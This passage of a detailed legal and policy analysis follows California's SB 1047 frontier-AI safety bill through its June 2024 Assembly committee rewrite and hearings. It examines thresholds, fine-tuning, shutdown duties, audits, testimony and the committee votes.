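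But the exemption mattered mainly after training, when a developer could test the finished model, find nothing dangerous and stop filing certifications. To address this, staff gave a second reason for abolishing it. They wrote that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. In April, however, Wiener had presented the threshold as the point at which testing became prudent. The staff's reasoning also conflicts with the previous page of their analysis, where they wrote that models of 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless".

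Suppose a company trained a very large model only on satellite images to forecast the weather. Under the 5 June text, it could have tested the model, claimed the exemption and been done. Under the committee's text, it would have had to keep a protocol, file certifications every year and hire an auditor from 2028. Its burden would have been lighter than that of a company with a dangerous model, since the safeguards only had to be reasonable, but it would have lasted as long as the model was in use. It is hard to see what safety the state would have gained.

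Opponents had therefore helped make the bill stricter by attacking its only exemption. They did gain from other changes, though. The rewrite removed the rule that a rival's discovery of a danger could make a company's earlier determination unreasonable. It also replaced the duty to implement all "covered guidance", which Senate staff had thought too vague, with a duty to "consider" guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable standard-setters.

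The committee's markup deleted the only clause that could have stopped a training run. That clause, in the 5 June text, barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after they had taken precautions. Senate staff had overlooked it when they answered the catch-22 objection. The markup replaced it with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent unreasonable risks. Committee staff did not mention the change in their explanations, although it would have been their best reply to anyone who feared that the bill would halt frontier research.

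### From hazardous capability to critical harm

Staff also removed the term "hazardous capability". The bill had defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable any of a list of harms, and a critical harm as any harm on that list. The amended text used only "critical harm", and the test became whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling one.

Staff presented this as simplification, but it also changed what developers had to assess. The old exemption depended on whether a model had a hazardous capability, regardless of its developer's safeguards. The new test was based on risk, which also depends on those safeguards. A model with useful knowledge of pathogens could pass if its developer restricted access and monitored users, although it could not have qualified for the old exemption. This made the test more realistic, since the abilities that help biologists also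 help attackers.

The rewrite dropped the old definition's rule that a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. The new text called for the protocol to describe how testing "assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". Conscientious developers would still have hired experts to try to break the model, but others could have argued that a written assessment was enough.

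### Three ways out for a developer

The 5 June text defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for an AI model, but excluded several groups, including "a computing cluster". Assembly staff asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train ChatGPT5.

A company that bought a computing cluster would probably still have counted as a developer, because the bill defined a cluster as a set of machines, not as the company that owned them. But the list of exclusions was careless, and a company with good lawyers could have argued about it for a long time. The committee's much clearer definition covered whoever performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold. It also dropped ownership, so a firm that bought a finished model and its weights would apparently have had none of a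 developer's duties, even if the original developer had gone out of business.

Staff found another loophole in the definition of "derivative model", which included unmodified copies. Most of the bill's duties did not apply to derivatives, and the definition did not require someone else to own or operate the copy. A developer could therefore train a model, copy it to different hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt. Staff closed this gap by applying the duties to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and making the developer responsible for both. The old text offered some protection because its duties before release fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", which would have been the same company, but this left the bill's main duties dependent on that phrase.

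Finally, staff questioned the word "refrain" in the 5 June text, which told developers to refrain from the commercial, public or widespread use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They looked up the word in Merriam-Webster, which mentions keeping oneself "from following a passing impulse", and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release a dangerous model. This reading is strained, since an order to refrain from something is normally an order not to do it. In April, Senate Judiciary staff had written that under the same provision the developer "is prohibited" from releasing such a model.

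The committee's replacement, "shall not use", made the command clearer but left its scope less clear. The ban covered using a model "commercially or publicly" and making it available for commercial or public use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the amended text did not mention private or not-for-profit use, which left it uncertain how the ban affected companies with in-house models. The old phrase "widespread use" might have covered a model used by thousands of a company's own employees. Under the new text, a developer still had to assess a model and put reasonable safeguards in place before using it at all, but the outright ban applied only to commercial or public use, so a laboratory that ran a dangerous model for its own research could have argued that the ban did not apply to it.

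### The stabbing robot

Under the 5 June text, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would have been much harder to cause without a covered model. Staff illustrated the problem with a hypothetical autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered such a robot, they wrote, because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

A stabbing spree would rarely cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so the bill would seldom have applied to one. But the reasoning holds for larger harms. If a model autonomously disabled a city's water supply, its developer should not escape liability just because human saboteurs could have done the same.

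According to staff, Wiener and the sponsors meant the clause to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced it with an exemption for harms caused or enabled by information a model outputs, if that information "is otherwise publicly accessible".

Staff described this as narrowing the exemption, and it did for robots and for cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, but it may have widened the exemption for weapons. A model could gather scattered papers on a pathogen, put the steps in the right order and answer a novice's questions without producing any fact that is missing from a university library. That help counted under the old wording if the attack would have been significantly more difficult without it, but under the new wording the developer could reply that all the information was public. This matters because much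 of the worry about AI and biological weapons is that models might make existing knowledge usable by people who could not use it before.

Staff called their solution imperfect and raised two other problems with it. It effectively gave advanced AI some of the protections that the internet has under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also ignored the possibility that the information online had come from another advanced AI. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), a copy of the 3 July version, shows that Wiener soon fixed the second problem by requiring that the information be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". The bill still did not cover the case of the novice with a patient tutor.

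### Whose models a developer had to switch off

CalChamber repeated its objection that the shutdown duty and liability for uses developers could not control would discourage them from publishing models openly. Wiener had tried to address this in his 5 June text by excluding models received under certain kinds of licence. CalChamber called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret, with some justification.

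The committee replaced the licence clause with a short list. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". That limit applied only to derivatives, but it covered downloaded copies because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A company that published a model's weights would therefore have had to be able to stop the model only on its own machines. Staff explained that the company could build this capability into the hardware instead of the model. Operators of large clusters would separately have had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train a covered model.

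This was probably the committee's most successful amendment. It addressed a specific fear in a few words and justified staff's remark that downloaded models would not contain an immutable kill switch.

The amendments did less to address the other half of CalChamber's complaint, that developers would be responsible for what strangers did with their models. Some duties, such as protection against theft, covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. But the duty to implement reasonable safeguards before release also covered derivatives that others controlled, and a developer could not release a model if a derivative of it posed an unreasonable risk. The threshold for fine-tuning determined how much of this responsibility fell on the original developer.

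### The fine-tuning calculation

Wiener's 5 June text treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the computing power that went into the original. The committee replaced this percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. Staff did not explain the change, but a fixed number is easier to apply because the person doing the fine-tuning does not need to know how much computing power the original used. The committee also deleted a requirement in Wiener's text that developers supply enough information to calculate the percentage.

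Anyone whose fine-tuning reached the threshold became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible. For the smallest models the bill covered, those trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was 30 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. Assembly staff wrote that the original developer therefore had to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third as much computing power as its original training, and that "it is not clear that this is possible".

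Staff supported this doubt with two figures about OpenAI's models. Leaked specifications for GPT-4, which staff warned might not be entirely reliable, listed 13 trillion tokens of training data. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training samples. One hundred samples of about 2,048 tokens each come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

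Staff did not do the division. It gives

200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000015,

or one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training. The bill's threshold was 30 per cent, or 0.3, which is about 20 million times larger. In operations, assuming that each token costs as much to process in fine-tuning as in training, a model of 10^26 operations would begin to change after about 1.5 × 10^18. The cluster that the bill defined as large could in theory do that in about a sixtieth of a second. It would need three and a half days to reach 3 × 10^25.

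Even if the leaked figure were ten times too high, or the developer passed the fine-tuning data through the model ten times, the gap would still be a factor of two million. Staff, if anything, overestimated the length of each sample, in which case the true gap would be larger. The amount of computing power spent on fine-tuning is therefore almost no guide to whether a model now behaves differently. Someone could change a model's behaviour many thousands of times and remain far below the threshold at which the bill would make them responsible for it.

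The calculation does not prove that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous. The change that OpenAI described may be only a new tone or a preferred answer format. Teaching a model chemistry that it never learned would presumably take far more data. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take very little, because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer them. Cheap fine-tuning is therefore most dangerous in models that have harmful knowledge but refuse to share it. A developer can at least test for that before release by fine-tuning the model itself and checking what it produces.

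Staff also overstated the duty by describing it as guaranteeing safety, when the bill asked for reasonable safeguards and reasonable assurance. A company that offered fine-tuning only through its own service could meet that standard by checking customers' data. A company that published its weights could not check anything after release, so it would have had to rely on tests and on keeping dangerous material out of the original training data. The burden therefore fell mainly on open developers, even though they had just been reassured.

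The committee tried to fix this by letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold by regulation, but no single number would have solved the problem. A threshold near 10^18 operations would have classified almost every small business that adapted a covered model as a covered developer, while one near 10^25 left the original developer responsible for nearly everything anyone did to its model. A better rule might have assigned responsibility based on the purpose of the fine-tuning or whether it materially contributed to the harm.

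### Who could change the thresholds

The Division would have had to issue its first regulations by 1 January 2027 and update them every year. It could have changed the number of operations that made a newly trained model a covered model, and the number for fine-tuning. Each update had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. If the Division had issued no regulations, the original numbers would have stayed in force.

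Umberg had suggested something like this in April. Staff gave good reasons why the threshold might need to be lowered or raised. GPT-4, which by their estimate was trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold, was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm, but better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. The European Union already used 10^25 as a comparable threshold. On the other hand, 10^26 might come to look small once developers were training models a thousand times larger, and the Division would then waste time on harmless models.

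The Division could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not change the rule that a model's training compute had to cost more than $100 million, a sum the bill indexed to inflation. At the 2024 prices that the bill's supporters assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so 10^25 cost about $10 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have covered the dangerous small model in staff's example. Staff wrote that the Legislature might have to act if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. They did not add that, because of the cost rule, their amendment would mostly have let the Division exempt models by raising the threshold. The $100 million minimum helped in the argument with startups, and staff relied on it to claim that the requirements were not onerous, but it would have exempted more and more developers as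 computing became cheaper.

### Auditors and a board

The 5 June text required the Division to set up an optional system for accrediting third parties to check developers' compliance. The committee made the checks compulsory from 1 January 2028. A developer would then have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. Senate staff had suggested mandatory audits in April, after the Future of Life Institute asked for them. Assembly staff gave no reason for the starting date, though the Division would have needed time to be set up, write standards and accredit auditors.

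Another provision of the bill required developers to make sure they followed their protocols by conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The committee changed this to audits "including through third party auditors". Without "as appropriate", a developer could have read the bill as requiring outside audits from the start, three years before the date staff gave in their explanation.

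The certificate was also hard to reconcile with staff's statement that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime. A private auditor would have issued it, but the state would have accredited the auditor, and nobody could have lawfully released a covered model without a certificate. Wiener had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he rejected advance government clearance. Even if the auditor's only job was to check whether the developer had followed the rules, one rule forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the auditor could hardly have certified compliance without judging whether the model was safe enough.

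LegiScan's copy of the 3 July text no longer requires a certificate before release. Developers would instead have had to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028 to report on their compliance and internal controls, list any failures and recommend improvements. The change made the requirement much less like a licence. It also weakened the check, since a company could have released a model months before an auditor looked at it.

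The final version of SB 1047 still required annual audits, unlike SB 53. The California Legislature's final text mentions the auditor's report, which it would have exempted from disclosure under the state's public records law. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists annual audits among the bill's main requirements.

The new powers led to the last major amendment. Staff pointed out that the Division would now decide which companies the bill covered and, by accrediting the auditors, how strictly to enforce the rules. To keep it accountable, the committee put it under a new Board of Frontier Models and moved it from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed three of the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community,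 the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. Staff hoped this mix would keep the Division's work fair and unbiased.

Industry and open-source developers thus had two guaranteed seats between them. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes involving weapons, infrastructure and public safety, but it reserved no seat for an expert in those fields. The academic member could have come from any discipline, though the two legislative appointments might have supplied such an expert. One industry member in five would not have given industry control of the board, but staff's concern for balance went mainly to the people whom the bill would regulate or worry. The final bill kept the board but not the Division. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*, the board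 would have approved regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency.

### What staff left for later

Assembly staff did not claim to have finished. After praising the amended bill, they wrote that "the devil will be in the details", and they listed the matters on which Wiener had agreed to keep working with the committee. He would restructure the enforcement provisions and expand the whistleblower protections with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was to hear the bill next. He would also:

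- move CalCompute from the Department of Technology to the state's university system;
- settle the structure and duties of the Board of Frontier Models;
- write a narrower exemption for harms that involve information;
- bring the bill's terms into line with industry usage without changing its overall effect.

The 3 July text only partly met these commitments. It reworded the information exemption and added an exemption for harm done by a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. But it left CalCompute with the Department of Technology. One paragraph on the safety protocol also still required developers to consider whether a model could create another in a way that "may generate hazardous capabilities", although the committee had removed the term "hazardous capabilities" from the bill's definitions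 two weeks earlier.

The list did not include fine-tuning. Staff had called it the more serious problem with the definition of a covered model and had doubted whether developers could meet the duty the bill imposed. They left that duty unchanged, except that the Division could change the number starting in 2027.

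## The Assembly Privacy hearing of 18 June 2024

SB 1047 was fourth on the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's agenda for 18 June, but the committee heard it first because Wiener arrived before any other author. Staff had published their rewrite of the bill the day before, and Wiener accepted it in his opening remarks. Supporters, opponents and members argued about the new text for most of an hour, though few of them had had time to study it.

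Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, kept to the Senate's rules of two witnesses a side and two minutes each. Members then questioned Wiener and both sides' witnesses. One question went to Chris Painter, an expert on model testing. Wiener had also brought him in April, when no senator asked him anything.

### The case for the bill

According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener said he wanted to support competition in AI and reduce its risks, though nobody could eliminate them. He said developers would have to look for a concrete danger of catastrophe, not a remote or theoretical one. He complained of "scare tactics online" suggesting that the bill would apply to tiny startups, and said the minimum of $100 million in training costs had not changed.

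Wiener described the main duty as a basic safety evaluation before training and another before release. This did not match the version of the bill he had just accepted. Before training, that version required a developer to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down. The assessment of the model came later. Staff had removed the judgement before training because it caused so much argument, but Wiener's summary seemed to include it again.

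Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who had testified in April about social media and her generation, now spoke mainly about AI companies. She said that trust in the largest ones was crumbling, that history showed industry would not regulate itself when doing so cost money, and that the companies attacking the bill had already voluntarily made similar commitments.

Ari Kagan, who had only registered his support in April, spoke for Economic Security California Action. He had also founded a startup that used AI to help nonprofits build better donation software. He said current models did not pose risks such as an attack that wiped out California's electric grid or another global pandemic, but the next generation might.

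### The case against

The first opposition witness, whom CalMatters lists only as an unidentified speaker, represented a San Diego company that forecasts the weather in thousands of microclimates. Farmers, wineries and the Nature Conservancy used his forecasts to manage water, fertiliser and controlled burns. He said he considered this work maths, though some people called it artificial intelligence. He conceded that the bill would not cover his model, but argued that rules for the most powerful models would still affect small companies that adapt them.

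Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said she was still reviewing the amendments. She called them the most substantial changes so far and the new structure more straightforward, but said they did very little to address CalChamber's fundamental concerns. She said the bill still had arbitrary thresholds, severe penalties for developers who were only one link in the AI supply chain, and liability for what others did with a model. She also disliked the Frontier Model Division's new power to change the computing threshold.

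Her testimony left out the "catch-22", CalChamber's main objection since March, because the committee had deleted the exemption it concerned. She still called the pre-training requirements impossible, but her example was now the shutdown capability. This example was weaker because companies can switch off models on their own machines, and committee staff had explained that a developer could build the capability into its hardware.

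Her better point was that nothing limited a shutdown to the dangerous uses of a model. If criminals misused a model through one product while hospitals and schools used it safely through others, a full shutdown would cut off all of them. The bill left developers to describe in their own protocols when they would shut a model down, which softens the objection, but a court could also order a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Still, a developer that can shut down a model completely can usually also cut off one customer, and nothing in the bill discouraged it from trying that first.

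### The queue at the microphone

Three people registered support after Kagan: Lea-Ann Tratten for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill's third sponsor; Teri Olle from Kagan's organisation; and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute. A fourth, Kimberly Rosenberger of the Service Employees International Union, arrived late and gave her support from the end of the opponents' queue.

Ten people spoke against the bill, more than at either Senate hearing. Most represented business groups, including TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council and the National Federation of Independent Business. One speaker registered opposition for both the Consumer Technology Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model. The only person who spoke as an individual, the machine learning engineer Chris Nicholson,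 said he had used AI tools to place nurses in nursing homes during the COVID pandemic.

Two groups, the software trade association BSA and California Life Sciences, were "opposed unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made particular changes. California Life Sciences wanted an exemption for its industry. Drug and biotechnology companies had reason to be nervous about a law on biological weapons, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also contain a lot of information about toxins.

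The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that often opposes regulation of online speech, joined the same queue to say "support if amended". Bauer-Kahan remarked that this had thrown her off. The foundation's position was closer to the sponsors' than to CalChamber's, although a count by queue would have put it with the opponents. Not all critics of the bill's wording wanted it to fail.

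### What is the harm in waiting?

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, said that members had heard about little else for six months. Many opponents thought the bill was premature because nobody yet knew the risks, and she asked Wiener what harm waiting would do.

Wiener answered by pointing to data privacy and social media. In both cases, he said, the industry had told legislators to wait until they knew what the harm was, and legislators uneasy about regulating technology had agreed. He said this led to a "complete disaster" on privacy and to the present problems with social media. He accepted that a heavy-handed law passed too early could damage innovation, but said his bill avoided that mistake because it required only an evaluation that companies said they were doing or planned to do.

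The comparison supports him on one point. Legislators find a practice much harder to change once an industry has built its business on it, and waiting may not even bring them clear evidence. Later that afternoon, when the committee debated SB 1504, Senator Henry Stern's cyberbullying bill, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal said that suicide among young people had risen by 60 per cent since 2011. After more than a decade in which the Legislature could watch, researchers still disagree about how much of that rise social media caused.

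But social media is a poor example of legislators doing nothing. Congress passed Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, in 1996, years before the large platforms existed. In the debate on Stern's bill, Bauer-Kahan said she had met someone who was present when the law was negotiated and called it the biggest regret of her life. She also said that Stern's bill required so little of the platforms because Section 230 allowed no more. On her account, the problem was an early law that nobody could correct. Opponents of SB 1047 could have used this as a warning against regulating a technology before anyone understands it, but none did. The risk is smaller for a state law, because the Legislature can amend its own laws much more easily than Congress can amend Section 230.

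The privacy example also shows a benefit of waiting. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and Wiener cited it a few minutes later in the hearing as a model for how SB 1047 would apply to companies outside the state. Legislators wrote that law with years of evidence about what companies did with personal data. People lost some privacy in the meantime, but legislators learned what to prohibit.

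Wiener's case for early action is stronger than his comparison suggests. Harm to privacy builds up gradually, so a late law can still prevent much of it. A pandemic or an attack on the power grid might come without smaller ones first, and a law passed afterwards would not help its victims. Kagan had made this argument when he said that California should not wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". Three Mile Island is an awkward example, because the federal government had licensed American nuclear reactors for decades before the 1979 accident, under rules far stricter than SB 1047.

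The bill would itself have produced the missing evidence by requiring developers to report incidents to the state. That may be the best answer to Irwin, but neither man gave it. Without such a requirement, a legislature waiting for evidence may learn only about the incidents that companies choose to disclose.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's narrower law followed a year later, and no disaster of the kind SB 1047 described happened in between. This is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because no model crossed the bill's computing threshold until 2025.

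### Promises already made

Wiener, Revanur and Kagan argued that the bill only made companies do what they had promised. Kagan named Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had made their latest promises at a summit in Seoul a month earlier. Sixteen companies there promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

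These promises are a good answer to the claim that safety evaluations were impossible, as Wiener pointed out several times. On paper, they went further than the amended bill in one respect. The companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, whereas the bill's outright ban on dangerous models covered only commercial or public use.

But the bill also differed from the promises in ways that mattered to the companies. In Seoul each company kept the right to set its own thresholds. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a senior officer would certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 outside auditors would check compliance. A company could keep its voluntary promises and still object to a law that penalized it for falling short.

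In a July letter, Anthropic told Wiener that it could not support the bill without amendments to reduce "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. OpenAI, whose commitments Kagan had cited, opposed the bill in an August letter and wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government, according to Fortune (2024).

The argument from promises also has an internal problem. If every company was going to keep its promises anyway, the bill would have cost them little but made nobody safer. It could improve safety only if at least one company would otherwise do less than it had promised, and the requirements would have added to that company's costs. Supporters therefore needed a reason to expect that some company would break its promises.

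Wiener's reason was that even if every company fully intended to test its models, nobody knew who would be running it in a year or five years, or how much pressure for profit they would face. Kagan's reason was that a company that tests carefully may fall behind one that does not. Voluntary commitments therefore put responsible companies at a disadvantage, whereas a law binds all companies equally. Kagan's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad character, and it gives careful companies a reason to want the law.

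The record since then is mixed. Google, Meta and OpenAI all published safety frameworks, as promised. But Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei still ran the company, so the change came from the competition Kagan had described rather than the new management Wiener had worried about.

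SB 53, now California law, covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as California Assembly staff noted in 2026. A developer can generally still rewrite its framework to promise less without breaking the law.

### What testing would take

Irwin asked how long tests for catastrophic dangers took and what they involved. Wiener called up Painter, the policy director of METR, who said that his organisation took no position on legislation.

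Painter estimated that, for the models then available, testers needed less than ten weeks to see early evidence that a model lacked the hazardous capabilities covered by the bill. He put the cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, and warned that the figures would vary between firms because people were still working out how to do the tests. For a $100 million training run, he said, testing would conservatively cost a single-digit percentage of that amount. The share would be 0.5 per cent if testing cost $500,000 and 5 per cent if it cost $5 million.

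This was the most useful testimony of the afternoon, because until then both sides had argued about the burden without numbers. It strongly supports the staff's claim that the requirements were "not onerous". By Sam Altman's account, OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, so a few weeks of testing would not have delayed it much.

Painter's estimate left out the cost of the written protocol, the annual certifications, the auditors and the lawyers. It also covered only the case in which the tests found nothing. A developer that found something would have to design and test safeguards, which could take much longer. The percentage was also based on a new model. A company that spent perhaps $30 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model past the bill's threshold would have paid the same $5 million for tests, about 17 per cent of its budget, unless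 it could reuse the original developer's results. Painter did not address the other half of Irwin's question, which was what testers do.

Irwin, who said she had worked a lot on cybersecurity, also doubted that the Frontier Model Division could hire the experts it needed. Senator Dave Min had raised the same problem in April. Wiener replied that the state had to pay competitive salaries. He added that the committee's amendments had reduced the Division's role by requiring developers to consider its guidance rather than follow it.

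That amendment eased the burden on developers, but the Division would still have had to write the guidance. The other amendments added to its duties, including accrediting auditors and revising the computing thresholds every year. Irwin suggested giving it fewer functions or relying more on federal standards. Wiener said he was open to changes, and in August he removed the Division from the bill altogether.

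### The weather company and the $100 million line

By June, the public argument was mainly about small companies. Wiener had held a town hall on 30 May and met startup founders separately, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He had promised further changes. Newsom had recently signalled that he would veto proposals that overregulated AI, so a bill that seemed to threaten startups risked a veto even with comfortable majorities in the Legislature.

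Irwin asked the opposition what would happen if the bill slowed the development of advanced models. The weather forecaster answered in part that he might become a covered developer himself. Better forecasts took a lot of energy and capital, he said, and he could see his company spending $100 million on training over its lifetime. He said he would then be liable if an arsonist picked the driest day using the same forecast that helped a farmer save water.

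The bill's cost threshold applied to training a single model, not to a company's lifetime spending, and the training also had to use more than 10^26 operations. The arson example had some basis, since a wildfire can easily do more than $500 million of damage and the bill's list of critical harms ended with other grave harms of comparable severity. But the committee had just excluded harms caused with information the public could get elsewhere, and forecasts of dry days are public. The bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards also did not oblige a forecaster to foresee every arsonist.

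He could have made a better argument by saying that a harmless weather model above the threshold was a nearly ideal example of what the committee had lost by deleting the limited duty exemption. Neither opposition witness made this point.

He also answered that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly, because they build on large models. If the law stopped a large model or discouraged investment in it, he said, everyone who had adapted it would suffer. Later that summer, the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders made the broader claim that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

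Painter's figures suggest that higher prices would have been a minor problem, because a developer could spread a few million dollars of testing over all its customers. The possible loss of open models is more serious. Startups that download free models depend on large companies to publish them. If those companies stopped publishing for fear of liability for strangers' modifications, startups would lose that source of models even if the bill never applied to them. Daylami raised the risk to open-source developers but did not connect it to the small firms that use their work.

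She told Irwin instead that a business might choose to develop AI in a neighbouring state without such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", because coverage depended on whether a company did business in California, as with the state's privacy law. If so, a company that still wanted Californian customers could not have avoided the bill by moving its laboratory to Nevada. OpenAI nonetheless repeated in August that companies would leave, Fortune reported.

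Irwin's last question was about Congress, where Jay Obernolte, a former Assembly colleague, was working on AI legislation. Wiener said he had spoken to Obernolte and knew of no specific bill Obernolte was pushing. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had announced a week earlier that he saw nothing significant moving on AI.

### The two Republicans who spoke

Josh Hoover asked the opposition witnesses what a better balance would look like. The weather forecaster said he would leave the details to policymakers, but thought the state should regulate harmful uses rather than the linear algebra taught in schools. He said the law already covered cybersecurity, fraud and impersonation. Such laws punish someone who attacks a power station, if the police can find them, but do not require anyone to check beforehand whether a model could help with the attack. His answer therefore did not really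 address the problem Hoover had described.

Hoover then asked Wiener why he had chosen his approach. Wiener said that some people had wanted him to require state licences, allow private lawsuits, and make developers liable even when they had acted reasonably, and that he had refused all three. He said the algebra was a matter of scale, because it produced models that would change the world.

Joe Patterson, the vice-chair, was friendly but unconvinced. Wiener had called the bill "light touch", and Patterson said nobody else had described it to him that way. The day before, he had seen people gathered outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did. He wondered whether the internet would have developed as it did if California had regulated it as heavily as it now regulated technology. He said Wiener's aim wasn't crazy and something needed to happen, but he wanted more time to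 hear from the companies affected.

Wiener replied that the opponents' real worry was liability, which Bauer-Kahan had already left to the Judiciary Committee. On the shortage of time, he said he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to invite comments and had received few until about two months before the hearing. Publishing the outline was an attempt to consult people, but it could not have warned anyone about amendments written in June 2024.

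### Bauer-Kahan and the European comparison

Bauer-Kahan spoke last. She apologised for the short notice, said her staff had been sending emails late into the night, and noted that everyone could discuss the bill again in the Judiciary Committee. As a former regulatory lawyer, she wanted a bill that companies could understand and follow, and she hoped even opponents now thought this bill met that standard. She called it reasonable, though she told Wiener she would not have called it light touch.

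She also said that nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm, and concluded that everyone agreed on which disasters to prevent. That fairly described the people at the hearing, but two organizations had disagreed in writing. The Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill, had asked Wiener in April to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and Chamber of Progress had dismissed the whole category of danger as speculative fiction.

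She asked the opponents why they fought this bill when the European Union's AI Act would require much more of them. She thought the Act would require licences for models this risky. Daylami answered that CalChamber had not had time to compare the two, and that others had told her the bill went further in some respects.

Each of them was partly right. The European law covers more models, since its threshold is ten times lower and has no minimum cost. It requires the developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to obtain a licence. It also does not require them to build a shutdown capability in advance or have an officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury, as SB 1047 would have. Bauer-Kahan's comparison is good evidence that companies could operate under duties like these, but it doesn't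 show that the Californian bill would have added nothing.

She then asked which enforceable federal rules conflicted with the bill. Daylami named none and said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal government produced before deciding whether California should add to it. Wiener complained that he had modelled parts of the bill on President Biden's executive order and then "promptly got criticized for doing that".

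### The roll call

The first roll call produced five ayes, one short of the six a bill needed to pass the eleven-member committee. Bauer-Kahan held the vote open for absent members, and three more voted aye at the end of the hearing. When the secretary asked whether Patterson had just left, Bauer-Kahan answered that he was not voting.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists eight ayes: Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Irwin, Lowenthal, Liz Ortega, Christopher Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson. All eight were Democrats, and only Bauer-Kahan and Irwin had spoken about the bill. Nobody voted no, and the committee's three Republicans, Patterson, Diane Dixon and Hoover, did not vote.

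The Republicans' other votes that day suggest that they abstained deliberately. All three voted against a bill about gift certificates and for one to protect the earnings of children who appear in their parents' online videos. The only other bill all three abstained on was Senator Josh Becker's AI Transparency Act.

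## The Assembly Judiciary analysis and hearing of 2 July 2024

Bauer-Kahan had left the question of liability to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, on which she also sat. The committee heard SB 1047 on 2 July and passed it 9 to 1. Its agenda that morning listed 20 bills, including Becker's AI Transparency Act and Stern's cyberbullying bill, and members came and went as they attended other committees. The chair, Ash Kalra, a Democrat from San Jose, took up SB 1047 right after another Wiener bill, on the companies that manage drug benefits.

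Privacy Committee staff had focused mainly on developers' obligations. The Assembly Judiciary Committee deals with who can sue whom and for how much, and its *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists SB 1047 under damages and civil penalties.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff published their analysis on 1 July. According to *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024), they wrote that highly trained models can behave unpredictably and attract people who want to use them for harm, and that powerful AI tools could help malicious people carry out more sophisticated attacks. They concluded that this unpredictability and the high stakes made "stringent oversight and safety protocols" necessary.

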